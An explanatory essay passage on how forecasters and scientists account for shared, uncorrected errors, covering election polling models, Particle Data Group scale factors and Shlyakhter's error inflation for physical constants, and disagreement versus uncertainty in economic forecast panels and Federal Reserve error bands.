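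FiveThirtyEight simulated polling errors that struck similar states together. In *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts*, Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024) review forecasting methods and count Sam Wang's approach at Princeton among those that treat all polls alike and essentially assume that aggregation takes care of their errors. In 2016, Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each, after polls had shown him behind in all three. That combination looks like several unlikely events if the states' polling errors are independent, but a single shared error could produce it.

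Trump's victory was 29 times as likely under a 71% forecast for Clinton as under a 99% forecast, which is considerable evidence against the more confident one. It does not prove that 71% was the right number, and it is much weaker evidence on whether 71% was better than, say, 60%.

In 2020, *The Economist*'s final forecast gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning and put his share of the two-party vote between 51.5% and 57.3%. He won with 52.3%, near the bottom of that range and 2.1 points below its midpoint. If the range is a 95% interval, its standard deviation is about 1.5 points, and an error of 2.1 points or more in either direction should occur about one time in six.

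The 97% chance of winning looks less secure than the vote share forecast. Biden carried Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each, and he needed them for an Electoral College majority. Roughly, a 97% chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that he needed about 51.6% of the national vote to win. With the same central forecast and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, his chance would have been about 87%, close to the 89% that FiveThirtyEight published. His victory doesn't settle which forecast was better, because it was only 1.09 times as likely under a 97% forecast as under an 89% one.

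For 2024, *The Economist*'s modellers allowed for more nonsampling error. In a reply to a reader of his post with Goodrich and Han, Gelman put the uncertainty about average national polling bias at something like 2.5 points, even on election day. In early July, the model gave the Republican an expected 51% of the two-party vote and a 75% chance of winning the Electoral College.

### Should the shared error be centred on zero?

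*The Economist*'s model treats overstating Democrats and overstating Republicans as equally likely before any polls come in. The polls do little to change that, because they cannot reveal an error they all share. Only outside information, such as the fundamentals, can provide some evidence of it.

Han and colleagues tested how much it matters that the model centres the shared error on zero. They reran it on 2016 polls from March until two weeks before the election, moving the centre by 0.75 of the error's standard deviation in each direction. When they assumed that polls favoured Democrats, Clinton's chances fell in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin together, and many electoral votes switched candidates in the simulations. They conclude that a headline figure such as "80%+" for the Democrat can be highly sensitive to where the error is centred.

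If a candidate's 80% chance depends on a single normally distributed error, moving the centre of that error's distribution by 0.75 standard deviations lowers the chance to about 54% or raises it to 94%. For the candidate at 51.5%, the same shift equals 1.9 points and, if it goes against her, lowers her chance from 72% to 44%.

The test also exposed an unintended asymmetry. A uniform polling error should affect all states in much the same way, but the model shifted its estimates less in states whose fundamentals favoured Democrats and more in those whose fundamentals favoured Republicans. There was no direct information about the error, so the model spread the adjustment according to its prior assumptions. A forecaster who enters a 2-point correction may therefore get different corrections in different states.

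Han and colleagues, citing Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, say polls have frequently violated the assumption that their errors are centred on zero. But the errors in that study averaged close to zero, as a wide distribution centred on zero would produce. Evidence for a different centre would have to show that the direction of the errors was predictable.

Gelman, Goodrich and Han report that state-level polling errors since 2000 correlate positively from one election to the next, so polls that overstated a party's support in a state were likely to do so again. The modellers left this pattern out because they assumed that pollsters were trying to correct their biases, and they acknowledge that they may have ignored useful information.

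How far a forecaster should shift the forecast depends on the strength of that correlation. If successive errors have the same variance and a correlation of c, the best correction is c times the last error. Subtracting the whole error improves the forecast only if c is above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.3, subtracting the whole error would raise the standard deviation from 2.5 to about 3.0 points, while the best partial correction would lower it only to 2.4. The forecaster would also have to estimate c from the same few elections.

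From 2018 to 2026, the polls' average absolute error on the margin was 2.4 points. Fully correcting each election's polls for the error in the previous election would have raised it to 4.5 points.

Correcting presidential years only by the previous presidential year, and midterms only by the previous midterm, would have done better, reducing the average miss from 3.0 points to 1.9 from 2020 to 2026. But this version of the rule was chosen after seeing the results, and it covers only four elections. It would also have failed in 2016. Branstetter and colleagues find that state polls leaned Republican in 2008 and 2012 but have leaned Democratic since 2014, so a correction based on 2012 would have moved the 2016 forecast further toward Clinton.

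Even a correction with a plausible cause can go out of date. Silver's model used to assume that Republicans would gain when pollsters switched from registered voters to likely voters, because Republicans had voted more reliably. By 2024 that relationship had almost completely reversed. Silver reset the assumed gain to zero and estimated the adjustment from polls that reported results for both groups. He also warns that modellers are too inclined toward "fighting the last war".

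A forecaster who assumes the shared polling error is centred on zero should still publish forecasts that assume other centres alongside the main one. Readers who see only one win probability cannot tell how much it depends on that assumption.

### Bounds that assume little about nonrespondents

All of these models treat the next polling error as another draw from the distribution that produced past errors. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, consider it controversial to assume repeated draws from a hypothetical population of polls. They instead propose the total margin of error mentioned earlier, which depends on stated assumptions about the people who did not answer.

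Let R be the response rate and N the number of respondents. If the pollster knows nothing about nonrespondents, Dominitz and Manski estimate a candidate's support by assuming that they split evenly, the midpoint of the possible range. The square root of the largest possible mean square error is then:

total margin of error = ½ √[R²/N + (1 − R)²]

The first term comes from sampling variance and the second from the largest possible squared bias. The formula omits the 1.96 multiplier used in conventional margins of error, so its results are not directly comparable with them.

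Dominitz and Manski apply this to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, which had 1,532 respondents and a response rate of about 1.4%. Trump received 54.4% of the two-party vote in the poll, with a conventional margin of error of ±2.5 points. With no assumption about nonrespondents, their estimate is 50.1% ± 49.3 points. Neither surveying more people nor averaging 20 polls would narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

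The margin narrows if the pollster assumes more about nonrespondents. If the pollster assumes that between 30% and 70% of them support Trump, the margin falls to ±19.7 points. If the pollster instead assumes that Trump's support is lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, but by no more than 10 points, the estimate becomes 49.5% ± 5.1. This last assumption combines shifting with widening, because it moves the centre of the interval as well as changing its width.

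The approach shows how much of a poll's apparent precision comes from assumptions about people who never answered. It also remains valid if the next election is unlike all earlier ones, provided the stated bounds are right. Without any assumptions, weighting by age, education or any other trait cannot reduce the largest possible bias.

An interval from about 1% to 99% would have contained the result of every competitive US election, but it does not distinguish a tie from a landslide, and it would be the same for a pollster with an excellent record as for one with a terrible record. Bounds also give no win probability, because they do not indicate which values inside them are more likely. Dominitz and Manski note that a Bayesian would also put a probability distribution over the range.

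Forecasters can choose that distribution largely from past elections. If the response rate is 1.4% and nonresponse causes a shared error of 2.5 points, nonrespondents differ from respondents by about 2.5 points after weighting. If differences of 40 or 50 points were common, polls would have missed by similar amounts, and they have not. Forecasters who ignore that record give up most of the information in the polls to guard against a kind of failure that has not yet occurred.

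## Scaling up error bars on physical constants

Pollsters can check their estimates against the election result. For physicists measuring a constant of nature, such as the speed of light or the mass of the electron, the closest equivalent is a later, far more precise measurement. Comparing old values with later ones shows how much error the earlier physicists failed to allow for.

The standard error of a measurement has two parts. Random error varies from one reading to the next, so a physicist can estimate it from the scatter of her readings. Systematic error, for example from a miscalibrated instrument, is the same in every reading, and she has to judge how large it might be. Laboratories that use the same method or reference data can share a systematic error, just as polls can.

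### How often later values fell outside the error bars

*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants, including the mass of the electron and the speed of light. The speed-of-light measurements ran from 1875 to 1958. The paper defined a surprise index, the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 old standard errors from the old value. If the old error bars were right and errors were normally distributed, the index would be about 2%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that Henrion and Fischhoff found values between about 10% and 40%.

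The recommended mass of the electron in 1961, for example, was 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). By 1990 it was 0.51099906, which is higher by 3.3 times the 1961 standard error. The 1990 value has held up much better. The table of constants from the Particle Data Group (2026) gives 0.51099895, which differs from it by only 0.7 times the 1990 standard error.

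Henrion and Fischhoff's explanation is that assessing systematic error requires subjective judgement, and that physicists are overconfident in the same way as subjects in psychology experiments. When psychologists ask people for 98% intervals, 20–45% of the true values typically fall outside, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that experts do badly too. Weather forecasters are an exception because they make many similar forecasts and quickly learn the outcomes, whereas a physicist may wait decades for a measurement good enough to reveal her error.

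Experience measuring a particular constant does not necessarily make its error bars more reliable. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), a book chapter by the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter, follows successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime. The errors and the stated uncertainties both shrank over time, so the errors did not get smaller relative to the uncertainties. Many measurements were off by more than two standard errors.

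### The Particle Data Group's scale factor

The Particle Data Group is an international collaboration that compiles measurements of particle properties and publishes a best value for each. It uses disagreement between experiments as a sign that their error bars are too small. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) describes the procedure. The group first averages the N measurements, weighting each by 1/δ², where δ is its standard error. It then calculates

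χ² = sum of [(measurement − average)/δ]²

If the stated errors are right and independent, χ² should be about N − 1. The next step depends on how far it exceeds that number:

- If χ²/(N − 1) is 1 or less, and there are no known problems with the data, the group accepts the average and its error.
- If the ratio is above 1, but not greatly, the group multiplies the error on the average by the scale factor S = √[χ²/(N − 1)].
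- If the ratio is very large, the group may reject the average altogether, or keep it and make an educated guess at the error.

Suppose three experiments give 10.0, 10.4 and 10.5, each ±0.1. Their average is 10.3, and its unscaled error is 0.1/√3, or 0.06. The measurements lie 3, 1 and 2 standard errors from the average, so χ² is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. If the error bars were accurate and the errors independent, χ² would be that large less than once in a thousand trials. The scale factor S is √(14/2), or about 2.6, so the error on the average grows from 0.06 to 0.15, and the 95% interval widens from ±0.11 to ±0.30.

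At least one of the three experiments probably reported too small an error, but the group does not know which. It therefore assumes that all three errors are too small by the same factor. Scaling them equally leaves the weights unchanged, so the average stays at 10.3 and only its error grows. Readers who disagree with the scaling can divide the published error by S to recover the original.

Imprecise experiments barely affect the average but can add a lot to χ², so the group calculates S only from experiments whose errors are below 3√N times the unscaled error of the average. In the example, this cutoff is 0.3, and all three experiments qualify.

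When two equally precise measurements disagree enough for scaling to apply, the scaled error is always half the distance between them, because the original error bars cancel out of the calculation. This seems a sensible way to express not knowing which experiment is right, but the result may not be much use as an average.

A post at Science 2.0 objects that a scale factor as large as 6 leaves an average without any meaning. Its example is the mass of a particle that the CDF experiment measured at 6,054 ± 7 MeV and the DZERO experiment at about 6,165 ± 16. The weighted average is 6,071 ± 6, and a scale factor of about 6 raises the error to 39. Later measurements put the mass near 6,046 MeV, which is within the scaled error but about four unscaled standard errors from the average. However, the average was further from the later value than CDF's result alone.

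The scale factor is also a noisy estimate when there are few experiments. With three experiments and correctly stated errors, S exceeds 1 about 37% of the time by chance. If the three experiments have independent errors but all state them at half their true size, S is still 1 or below about 22% of the time, in which case the group makes no correction.

### Errors that leave the scale factor near 1

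If S were applied to polls, it would account for excess variance but not shared error. A shared error shifts the average and every measurement by the same amount, so it doesn't change χ². If three experiments give 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4, each ±0.1, then χ² is 2, S is exactly 1, and the error on the average stays at 0.06. If all three relied on a faulty reference value that lowered their results by 0.5, the true value is 10.8, almost nine standard errors above the average.

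Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 had an error of this kind, converging on a value about 17 km/s below the modern one. In 1941 the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which physicists did not correct until microwave methods came into use in the late 1940s. The speed is now defined as exactly 299,792.458 km/s, so Birge's value was off by about four times its stated uncertainty.

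Four invented measurements of 299,770, 299,773, 299,776 and 299,777 km/s, each ±10, illustrate how S behaves in such a case. Their average is 299,774 ± 5 km/s, with a χ² of only 0.3 and a scale factor of 0.3. The group's rule would therefore leave the error at 5 km/s, although the average is more than 18 km/s too low.

Measurements can also agree because physicists know what answer to expect. An experimenter whose result looks wrong may search hard for mistakes, then stop searching once the result matches earlier work. Physicists have called this "intellectual phase locking" or the bandwagon effect. It makes the results less independent and reduces the scatter that would have revealed a problem. A χ² far below N − 1 may be a sign of this, but it may also mean that the experimenters overstated their random errors.

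Jesse DuMond, who worked on the constants, wrote in *Physics Today* that consistency is the only test available to the physical sciences. This fairly describes a physicist's position before better measurements are made.

Physicists can allow for a shared error directly only if experimenters have identified it and estimated its size. If several experiments have the same systematic uncertainty Δ, the Particle Data Group can average them using only their separate errors, then add Δ in quadrature to the error of the average. For N experiments with equal separate errors σ, the variance of the average is σ²/N + Δ², the same formula as for polls.

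The group acknowledges that the scale factor does not show which measurements to trust, since sometimes the outlier is right and the main body of data is wrong. Citing earlier work by the physicist Barry Taylor, it says this is "not infrequent" and that choosing which data to include matters more than choosing an averaging formula. It considers its own task easier than estimating the fundamental constants, because random errors in particle data are often at least as large as systematic ones.

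### Estimating the inflation from later values

Shlyakhter used past misses instead of present disagreement. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, paired the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent one. He had 79 pairs for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering lengths, which describe how strongly nuclei scatter neutrons. For each pair he calculated

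x = (new value − old value)/old standard error

He kept a pair only if the new standard error was at most a quarter of the old one. This condition matters because the new value is treated as the true value. If the new measurement were only as precise as the old one, even accurate error bars would give |x| above 2 about 16% of the time instead of 5%.

Depending on the data set, 15% to 30% of the old values were more than two standard errors from the new ones. About 5% were more than four standard errors away, roughly 700 times the share that a normal distribution predicts. Multiplying every error bar by one constant was not enough, because the tails were too heavy for even a wider normal distribution to fit well.

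Shlyakhter's model assumes that each error is normal but that its true standard deviation is t times the stated one. The factor t varies from measurement to measurement and is never below 1. He gave it half of a bell curve:

f(t) = √(2/π) × (1/u) × exp[−(t − 1)²/(2u²)], for t ≥ 1

The single parameter u describes how badly physicists tend to understate their errors. If u is 0, then t is always 1 and the error bars are correct. If u is 1, the true standard deviation averages about 1.8 times the stated one. The probability of a miss larger than k stated standard errors is then

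P(|x| > k) = ∫ f(t) × erfc[k/(t√2)] dt, from t = 1 to infinity

Here erfc, the complementary error function, gives the chance that a normal error with standard deviation t exceeds k in either direction. The integral averages that chance over the possible values of t. The Student's t distributions considered for election forecasts also average normal distributions over an uncertain standard deviation.

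For physical measurements, Shlyakhter found that u was about 1. The 95% interval then extends 3.8 stated standard errors either side of the value instead of 1.96, so it is almost twice as wide. The formula gives a different inflation factor for each level of confidence:

| Interval | Standard errors if errors are normal | Standard errors if u = 1 | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
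| 95% | 1.96 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 2.6 | 5.7 | 2.2 |

An average of 10.3 ± 0.06 from three experiments that agree would normally have a 95% interval of ±0.11. The scale factor would leave this interval unchanged, but Shlyakhter's method would widen it to about ±0.22. The extra width comes from the record of other measurements, so it applies even when the three experiments agree.

The method does not distinguish one laboratory's errors from errors shared by all laboratories. Its inflation factor of 1.9 was estimated from single measurements, so it may not suit an average. If most errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average, and the factor could widen the interval too much. If most are shared, the factor could widen the interval too little, because averaging has already shrunk the error bar it multiplies. Comparing old averages with later values would give a better estimate.

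The choice of data also affects u. Shlyakhter dropped every pair with a miss of more than ten standard errors to exclude blunders, so someone who wants protection against blunders needs heavier tails than his. He also took the earliest measurement of each quantity, which may have been less reliable than later ones, although measurements of the neutron's lifetime show no sign of having become more reliable. Hammitt and Shlyakhter suggest testing versions of the model in which t can fall below 1, since some error bars are too wide.

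Overconfidence varies by field, so the physical constants are not a universal guide. Shlyakhter found a similar pattern in chemists' repeat measurements of uranium in about 200 soil samples from a former weapons plant in Ohio, but u was about 3 for projections of population and energy use. He recommends choosing the data set most like the case at hand, and admits that often only partly relevant records exist.

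### Current practice

Erler and Ferro-Hernandez (2020), in *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors*, propose a more general statistical method that explicitly allows for unknown systematic effects. One simple way to allow for them is to add the same extra variance to every measurement until χ² falls to N − 1. In the example of 10.0, 10.4 and 10.5, this gives an error of 0.15, the same as the scale factor. The two methods differ when some experiments are more precise than others, because the extra variance makes the weights more equal, which changes the average. Neither method can detect an error that all the experiments share.

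The Particle Data Group's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026) lists 3,200 new measurements from 903 papers. Much of the group's work is selecting data before it scales any error bars. It often asks outside experts which results to trust, and it usually drops old measurements once much more precise ones appear. Its plots of past averages mostly show values becoming more precise while staying consistent with earlier ones, though values occasionally make large jumps.

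CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, publishes the standard values of the fundamental constants. NIST, the US standards institute, uses CODATA's 2022 adjustment in its database, *Fundamental Physical Constants*. An adjustment fits all the constants together by least squares, so that they satisfy the equations linking them. This lets physicists check one kind of experiment against another, which can expose errors common to a single method. They must still judge which data to include. For the 1986 adjustment, Cohen and Taylor (1987) deleted observations that were discrepant or carried little weight.

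Physicists could instead report wider error bars from the start. In *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, Grégis (2019) describes a disagreement over whether stated uncertainties should favour safety or precision. Wider error bars would miss the true value less often, but they would also make conflicts between experiments harder to notice. If the three experiments in the example had reported ±0.2 instead of ±0.1, χ² would have been 3.5. Chance alone produces a value at least that large about 17% of the time, so physicists would have had little reason to look for a mistake.

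Shlyakhter therefore recommends that analysts calculate the uncertainty by the standard method, then apply the inflation factor as a separate, clearly stated step. Other physicists can then use the original error bars to look for conflicts, and people who need a reliable interval can use the wider one.

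## Disagreement and error in panels of economic forecasters

Unlike most physicists, economic forecasters learn how wrong they were within a year or two. The best-known panel is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has run every quarter since 1968, so researchers can compare its members' disagreement with the size of their errors. Diebold and colleagues estimated the panel's correlated errors.

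### The panel and its questions

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research ran the survey until the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters*. The panelists work at banks, consulting firms, universities and similar institutions. The Philadelphia Fed labels their forecasts with ID numbers instead of names, so researchers can follow one person's answers over time.

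Panelists answer just after the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP. The economists Croushore and Stark report that panelists have about a week to reply. They all start from the same new data, so their forecasts all miss any news that arrives after the deadline.

A point forecast is a single number, such as 2.1% inflation next year. The survey has also collected probability forecasts for output and prices since it began. In these, each panelist divides 100% among several ranges, such as 15% for inflation below 1.5%, 60% for inflation between 1.5% and 2.5%, and 25% for anything higher. The spread of those probabilities shows how uncertain each panelist is, whereas disagreement is the spread of point forecasts across the panel. If all 40 panelists forecast 2% inflation but each thought 0% or 4% was quite possible, disagreement would be zero and stated uncertainty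 would be large.

*Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) found that most point forecasts were close to the centre of the same forecaster's probability distribution. The exceptions tended to be more optimistic about the economy than the distribution was.

Stated probabilities are not always a reliable measure of uncertainty either. In *Forecast Uncertainty—Ex Ante and Ex Post* (2014), Clements found that forecasters were overconfident at horizons of a year or more but underconfident at short ones. Many survey questions refer to a calendar year, so the horizon shrinks with each survey that year. A forecaster should be much less uncertain about this year's inflation in November than in February, even if the economy is no more stable.

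### Uncertainty as disagreement plus shared shocks

Economists often use disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty because it is easy to calculate. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, worked out what this leaves out. They split each forecaster's error into a shared and an individual part, as in the model for polls:

error of forecaster i = λ + εᵢ

Here λ comes from shocks that hit the economy after everyone has replied, such as a jump in oil prices, and εᵢ comes from the forecaster's own model, information and judgement. Their variances are again τ² and σ². Under the same assumptions as before, the formula follows in three steps:

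1. The error of a typical forecaster has variance τ² + σ². Lahiri and Sheng call this the aggregate forecast uncertainty.
2. Subtracting the panel's average from one forecast removes λ, because both contain it. Only differences between the individual errors remain, so the expected variance of the forecasts around their average is σ². (This uses n − 1 as the divisor.)
3. Disagreement, measured as a variance, therefore estimates σ², and so:

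uncertainty = τ² + disagreement

The same algebra applies to surveys of AI timelines, but there too the answers alone do not reveal τ².

Suppose 40 economists forecast inflation a year ahead. Their forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and shared shocks add an error with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. A typical forecaster's error then has a variance of 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12 points. An analyst who used disagreement alone would estimate that standard deviation at 0.5 points. Her 70% interval around the panel's average would be about ±0.5 points and would contain the outcome only about 40% of the time.

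The table extends the example to a shorter and a longer horizon, again with invented numbers.

| Horizon | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Shared shocks (standard deviation) | Typical forecaster's error (standard deviation) | Disagreement's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 59% |
| 4 quarters | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.12 | 20% |
| 8 quarters | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 10% |

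Shared shocks matter more at long horizons because more of them can accumulate before the outcome. Lahiri and Sheng tested this against the panel's probability forecasts and found that disagreement was a reasonable proxy for uncertainty at short horizons and in calm periods, but a poor one at long horizons and when shared shocks were volatile.

Even in calm periods, disagreement may track changes in uncertainty better than it tracks the level of uncertainty. If τ² stays at 1.0, a rise in disagreement from 0.25 to 0.50 also raises total uncertainty by 0.25. But disagreement does not reflect a rise in τ² from 1.0 to 4.0 if the forecasters still agree as closely as before.

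Other researchers using the same survey have reached different conclusions about whether disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty. Giordani and Söderlind (2003), in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, found that it was a better proxy than earlier work had suggested, but also that forecasters underestimated inflation uncertainty. Rich and Tracy (2010), in *The Relationships among Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty*, found little evidence that disagreement was a useful proxy.

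The error correlations that Diebold and colleagues estimated give a rough idea of the gap between disagreement and error. Disagreement's share of the variance is one minus the correlation, or about 20% for output growth and 40% for inflation. For a large panel, the standard deviation of the average forecast's error should then be about 2.0 times the standard deviation of the individual forecasts for growth, and 1.2 times for inflation. These multipliers are averages over calm and turbulent years, so they would be too small for a year with an unusually large shock.

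### Whose uncertainty the formula measures

Lahiri and Sheng's formula describes one typical forecaster. The panel's average is a little more accurate. In the example, its error has a standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 1.12 for the typical forecaster.

Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2022) argue in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* that policymakers should nonetheless use the larger figure, treating the pooled forecast as if it came from a forecaster drawn at random. This is a sensible precaution if policymakers doubt that the individual errors cancel. However, the larger figure slightly overstates the error of the average itself.

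Averaging the panelists' probabilities produces a pooled distribution whose variance equals the average variance that individuals state plus their disagreement. If every forecaster correctly stated a standard deviation of 1.12 points, the pooled standard deviation would be 1.22 points, which is too wide. If they were overconfident and stated 0.6, it would be 0.78, which is still too narrow. Pooling therefore corrects part of the forecasters' overconfidence, but only by the amount they disagree.

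### How the Federal Reserve builds error bands

Four times a year, the US Federal Reserve publishes economic projections by the members of its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, and by the other regional bank presidents who attend its meetings. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) reports the median, the full range, and a "central tendency" that excludes the three highest and three lowest projections. The range and the central tendency measure disagreement, but readers can easily mistake them for forecast intervals.

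The table compares projected output growth from the Federal Reserve's *Table data for charts presented with Summary of Economic Projections* (2020) with actual growth from a later Federal Reserve release (2024).

| Year | Median projection, September 2020 | Central tendency | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −3.7% | −4.0% to −3.0% | −1.1% |
| 2021 | 4.0% | 3.6% to 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 2022 | 3.0% | 2.5% to 3.3% | 0.7% |
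| 2023 | 2.5% | 2.4% to 3.0% | 3.1% |

All four outcomes were outside the central tendency, though the 2023 outcome was only just outside it. These were exceptional years, and the four projections date from a single meeting, so they are not four independent tests. Some of the misses also reflect revised data. Growth in 2019 was 2.3% in the 2020 release but 3.2% in the 2024 release.

The Federal Reserve has a separate method for estimating how far its projections might miss. Reifschneider and Tulip (2007), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook from Historical Forecasting Errors*, set out the original version, and Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, updated it. The calculation works as follows:

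1. Collect past forecasts from several sources. These are the FOMC, the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a commercial survey of economists.
2. Group the forecasts by horizon and by the time of year when the forecasters made them, since a December forecast for next year should be more accurate than one from March.
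3. For each source, square the errors from the past twenty years, average them and take the square root. This gives the root mean square error.
4. Average the root mean square errors of the different sources, then add the result to the FOMC's median projection and subtract it to get the band.

If errors are normal and average zero, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the forecast, which the Federal Reserve rounds to 70%. A 95% band would be almost twice as wide. The method measures the spread of past errors around zero rather than around their average, so any past bias widens the band without moving its centre.

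Reifschneider and Tulip found that the forecasters were about equally accurate, which supports pooling their records. They also found that the 2008 financial crisis considerably raised the estimated uncertainty about growth and interest rates but barely changed the estimate for inflation. They concluded that bands of one root mean square error were a reasonable approximation, especially alongside the participants' own views on whether uncertainty was unusually high or low.

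Steil and Schuster (2026) say in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless* that the FOMC's inflation forecasts have been systematically worse than the private sector's, disputing the idea that forecasters are similarly accurate. If so, a band based on the average forecaster's record is too narrow for the FOMC's projections.

### The inflation of 2021–2022

Before 2021, the error band for inflation a year ahead was about ±1 percentage point. In December 2020, the FOMC's median projection for inflation in 2021 was 1.8%, and individual projections ranged from 1.2% to 2.3%. The median in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was also close to 2%. Inflation in 2021 was nearly 6%, about 3.5 points above the highest FOMC projection.

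The policymakers raised their median forecast for 2022 to 2.6%, but inflation was again nearly 6%. The table gives the FOMC's median forecasts each December for inflation the following year, based on the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve prefers. Outcomes are approximate because the government revises the data.

| Year | Median projection | Outcome | Outcome minus projection (points) | Inside a ±1 point band? |
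|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.9% | 1.3% | −0.6 | Yes |
| 2021 | 1.8% | 5.8% | +4.0 | No |
| 2022 | 2.6% | 5.8% | +3.2 | No |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 2.8% | −0.3 | Yes |
| 2024 | 2.4% | 2.5% | +0.1 | Yes |
| 2025 | 2.5% | 2.8% | +0.3 | Yes |

Four of the six outcomes (67%) fell inside the band, close to the 70% expected, but the two misses were too large. A 95% band of about ±2 points would also have contained only four. If errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, a miss of 4 points or more would occur about once in 16,000 years. Under a Student t distribution based on twenty errors, it would occur about once in 1,400 years, which is still implausibly rare.

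A more likely explanation is that the twenty years before 2021 contained too few large inflation shocks. Forecasters had also badly underestimated inflation in 1973–74 and 1979–80, but those errors were too old to fall within a twenty-year window.

The misses of 2021 and 2022 then entered the window and widened later bands. As a rough estimate, if the squared errors in the window averaged 1.0 before 2021, replacing two of them with 4.0² and 3.2² raises the average to (18 + 16 + 10.2)/20, or 2.2, and widens the band from ±1.0 to ±1.5 points. The small errors since then reduce it to about ±1.4. The official bands will differ somewhat because they average several forecasters' errors and use the consumer price index.

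In September 2026, the FOMC's median projection for inflation in 2027 was 2.3%, according to Reuters' *Fed forecasts see latest hike followed by another before end of year* (2026). A band of ±1.4 points would give a 70% range of 0.9% to 3.7%. The committee also expected 3.7% inflation for 2026, up from a median of 2.4% the previous December. If inflation does come in at 3.7%, the December projection will have been off by 1.3 points, outside the old band but just inside the wider one.

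### Whether to shift the inflation forecast as well

The recent errors were mostly in one direction. Steil and Schuster point out that the FOMC's median projections for inflation two and three years ahead are almost always very close to its 2% target. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Kevin Warsh says inflation has been above the target for more than five years. The longer-range projections for those years were therefore too low.

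Steil and Schuster interpret these projections as statements of where policymakers want inflation to go, not as estimates of where it will be. That would also make disagreement an especially misleading measure of uncertainty at long horizons. If every participant writes down the target, their projections agree most closely for the years they know least about.

Five years of high inflation are weak evidence for adding a percentage point to every long-range projection, because they are closer to one episode than to five separate tests. The same rule would have made the forecasts worse for most of the 2010s, when inflation was usually below 2%.

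Forecast errors in the euro area have also changed direction. *Learning from misses* (Bobasu and Pierluigi, 2026) shows that projections by the staff of the European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks tended to underestimate growth before the pandemic. Since 2023 they have tended to overestimate it, and inflation has been lower than expected. Correcting the recent growth forecasts for the earlier bias would have made them worse.

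Bobasu and Pierluigi suggest using forecast errors to infer what kind of shock forecasters missed. If growth and inflation are both higher than expected, the cause is usually strong demand. If inflation is higher but growth is lower, a supply problem is more likely. Inflation in both 2021 and 2022 was far higher than the FOMC projected in September 2020. Growth was 1.4 points higher than projected in 2021 and 2.3 points lower in 2022, so by this rule the FOMC missed strong demand in the first year and a supply shock in the second. The two large inflation errors may therefore have had partly different causes, which makes a single fixed correction harder to justify.

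### When volatility changes

Error bands rely on future errors being about as large as past ones. Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025), in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, write that historical patterns may no longer be reliable benchmarks after the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and recent trade tensions. Bands based on a calm period will be too narrow if volatility has since risen, and bands that still include errors from old crises will be too wide if it has fallen.

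One response is to use a rolling window, as the Federal Reserve does with its twenty-year window, but the bands then adjust slowly at first and later abruptly. The 2021 error counts fully in every band through 2041 and drops out in 2042. A longer window would keep rare shocks in the record but make the bands too wide in calm periods. If a fifty-year record has four errors of 4 points and a root mean square error of 1 point in the other years, the band is ±1.5. In a calm period with a true standard deviation of 1 point, that band would contain 87% of outcomes instead of 70%.

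Another approach lets the variance change over time and gives recent errors more weight. Lahiri and Sheng favour such models, known as GARCH models, for estimating the variance of shared shocks. A simple version sets the new variance to 80% of the old variance plus 20% of the latest squared error. The table applies it to the FOMC's inflation errors, starting from a band of ±1.0 for 2021, and compares it with the twenty-year window.

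| Band for | Twenty-year window (points) | Recent errors weighted more (points) | Actual error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ±1.0 | ±1.0 | +4.0 |
| 2022 | ±1.3 | ±2.0 | +3.2 |
| 2023 | ±1.5 | ±2.3 | −0.3 |
| 2026 | ±1.4 | ±1.6 | +1.3 (projected) |

Weighting recent errors more heavily would have widened the 95% band for 2022 from the rolling window's ±2.6 points to ±3.9, enough to contain the miss. But it would have made the 2023 band much wider than necessary, and neither method would have widened the band before the first large error. The 80% and 20% weights are only illustrative, and a forecaster who chose them after seeing 2021 would be fitting the method to the result.

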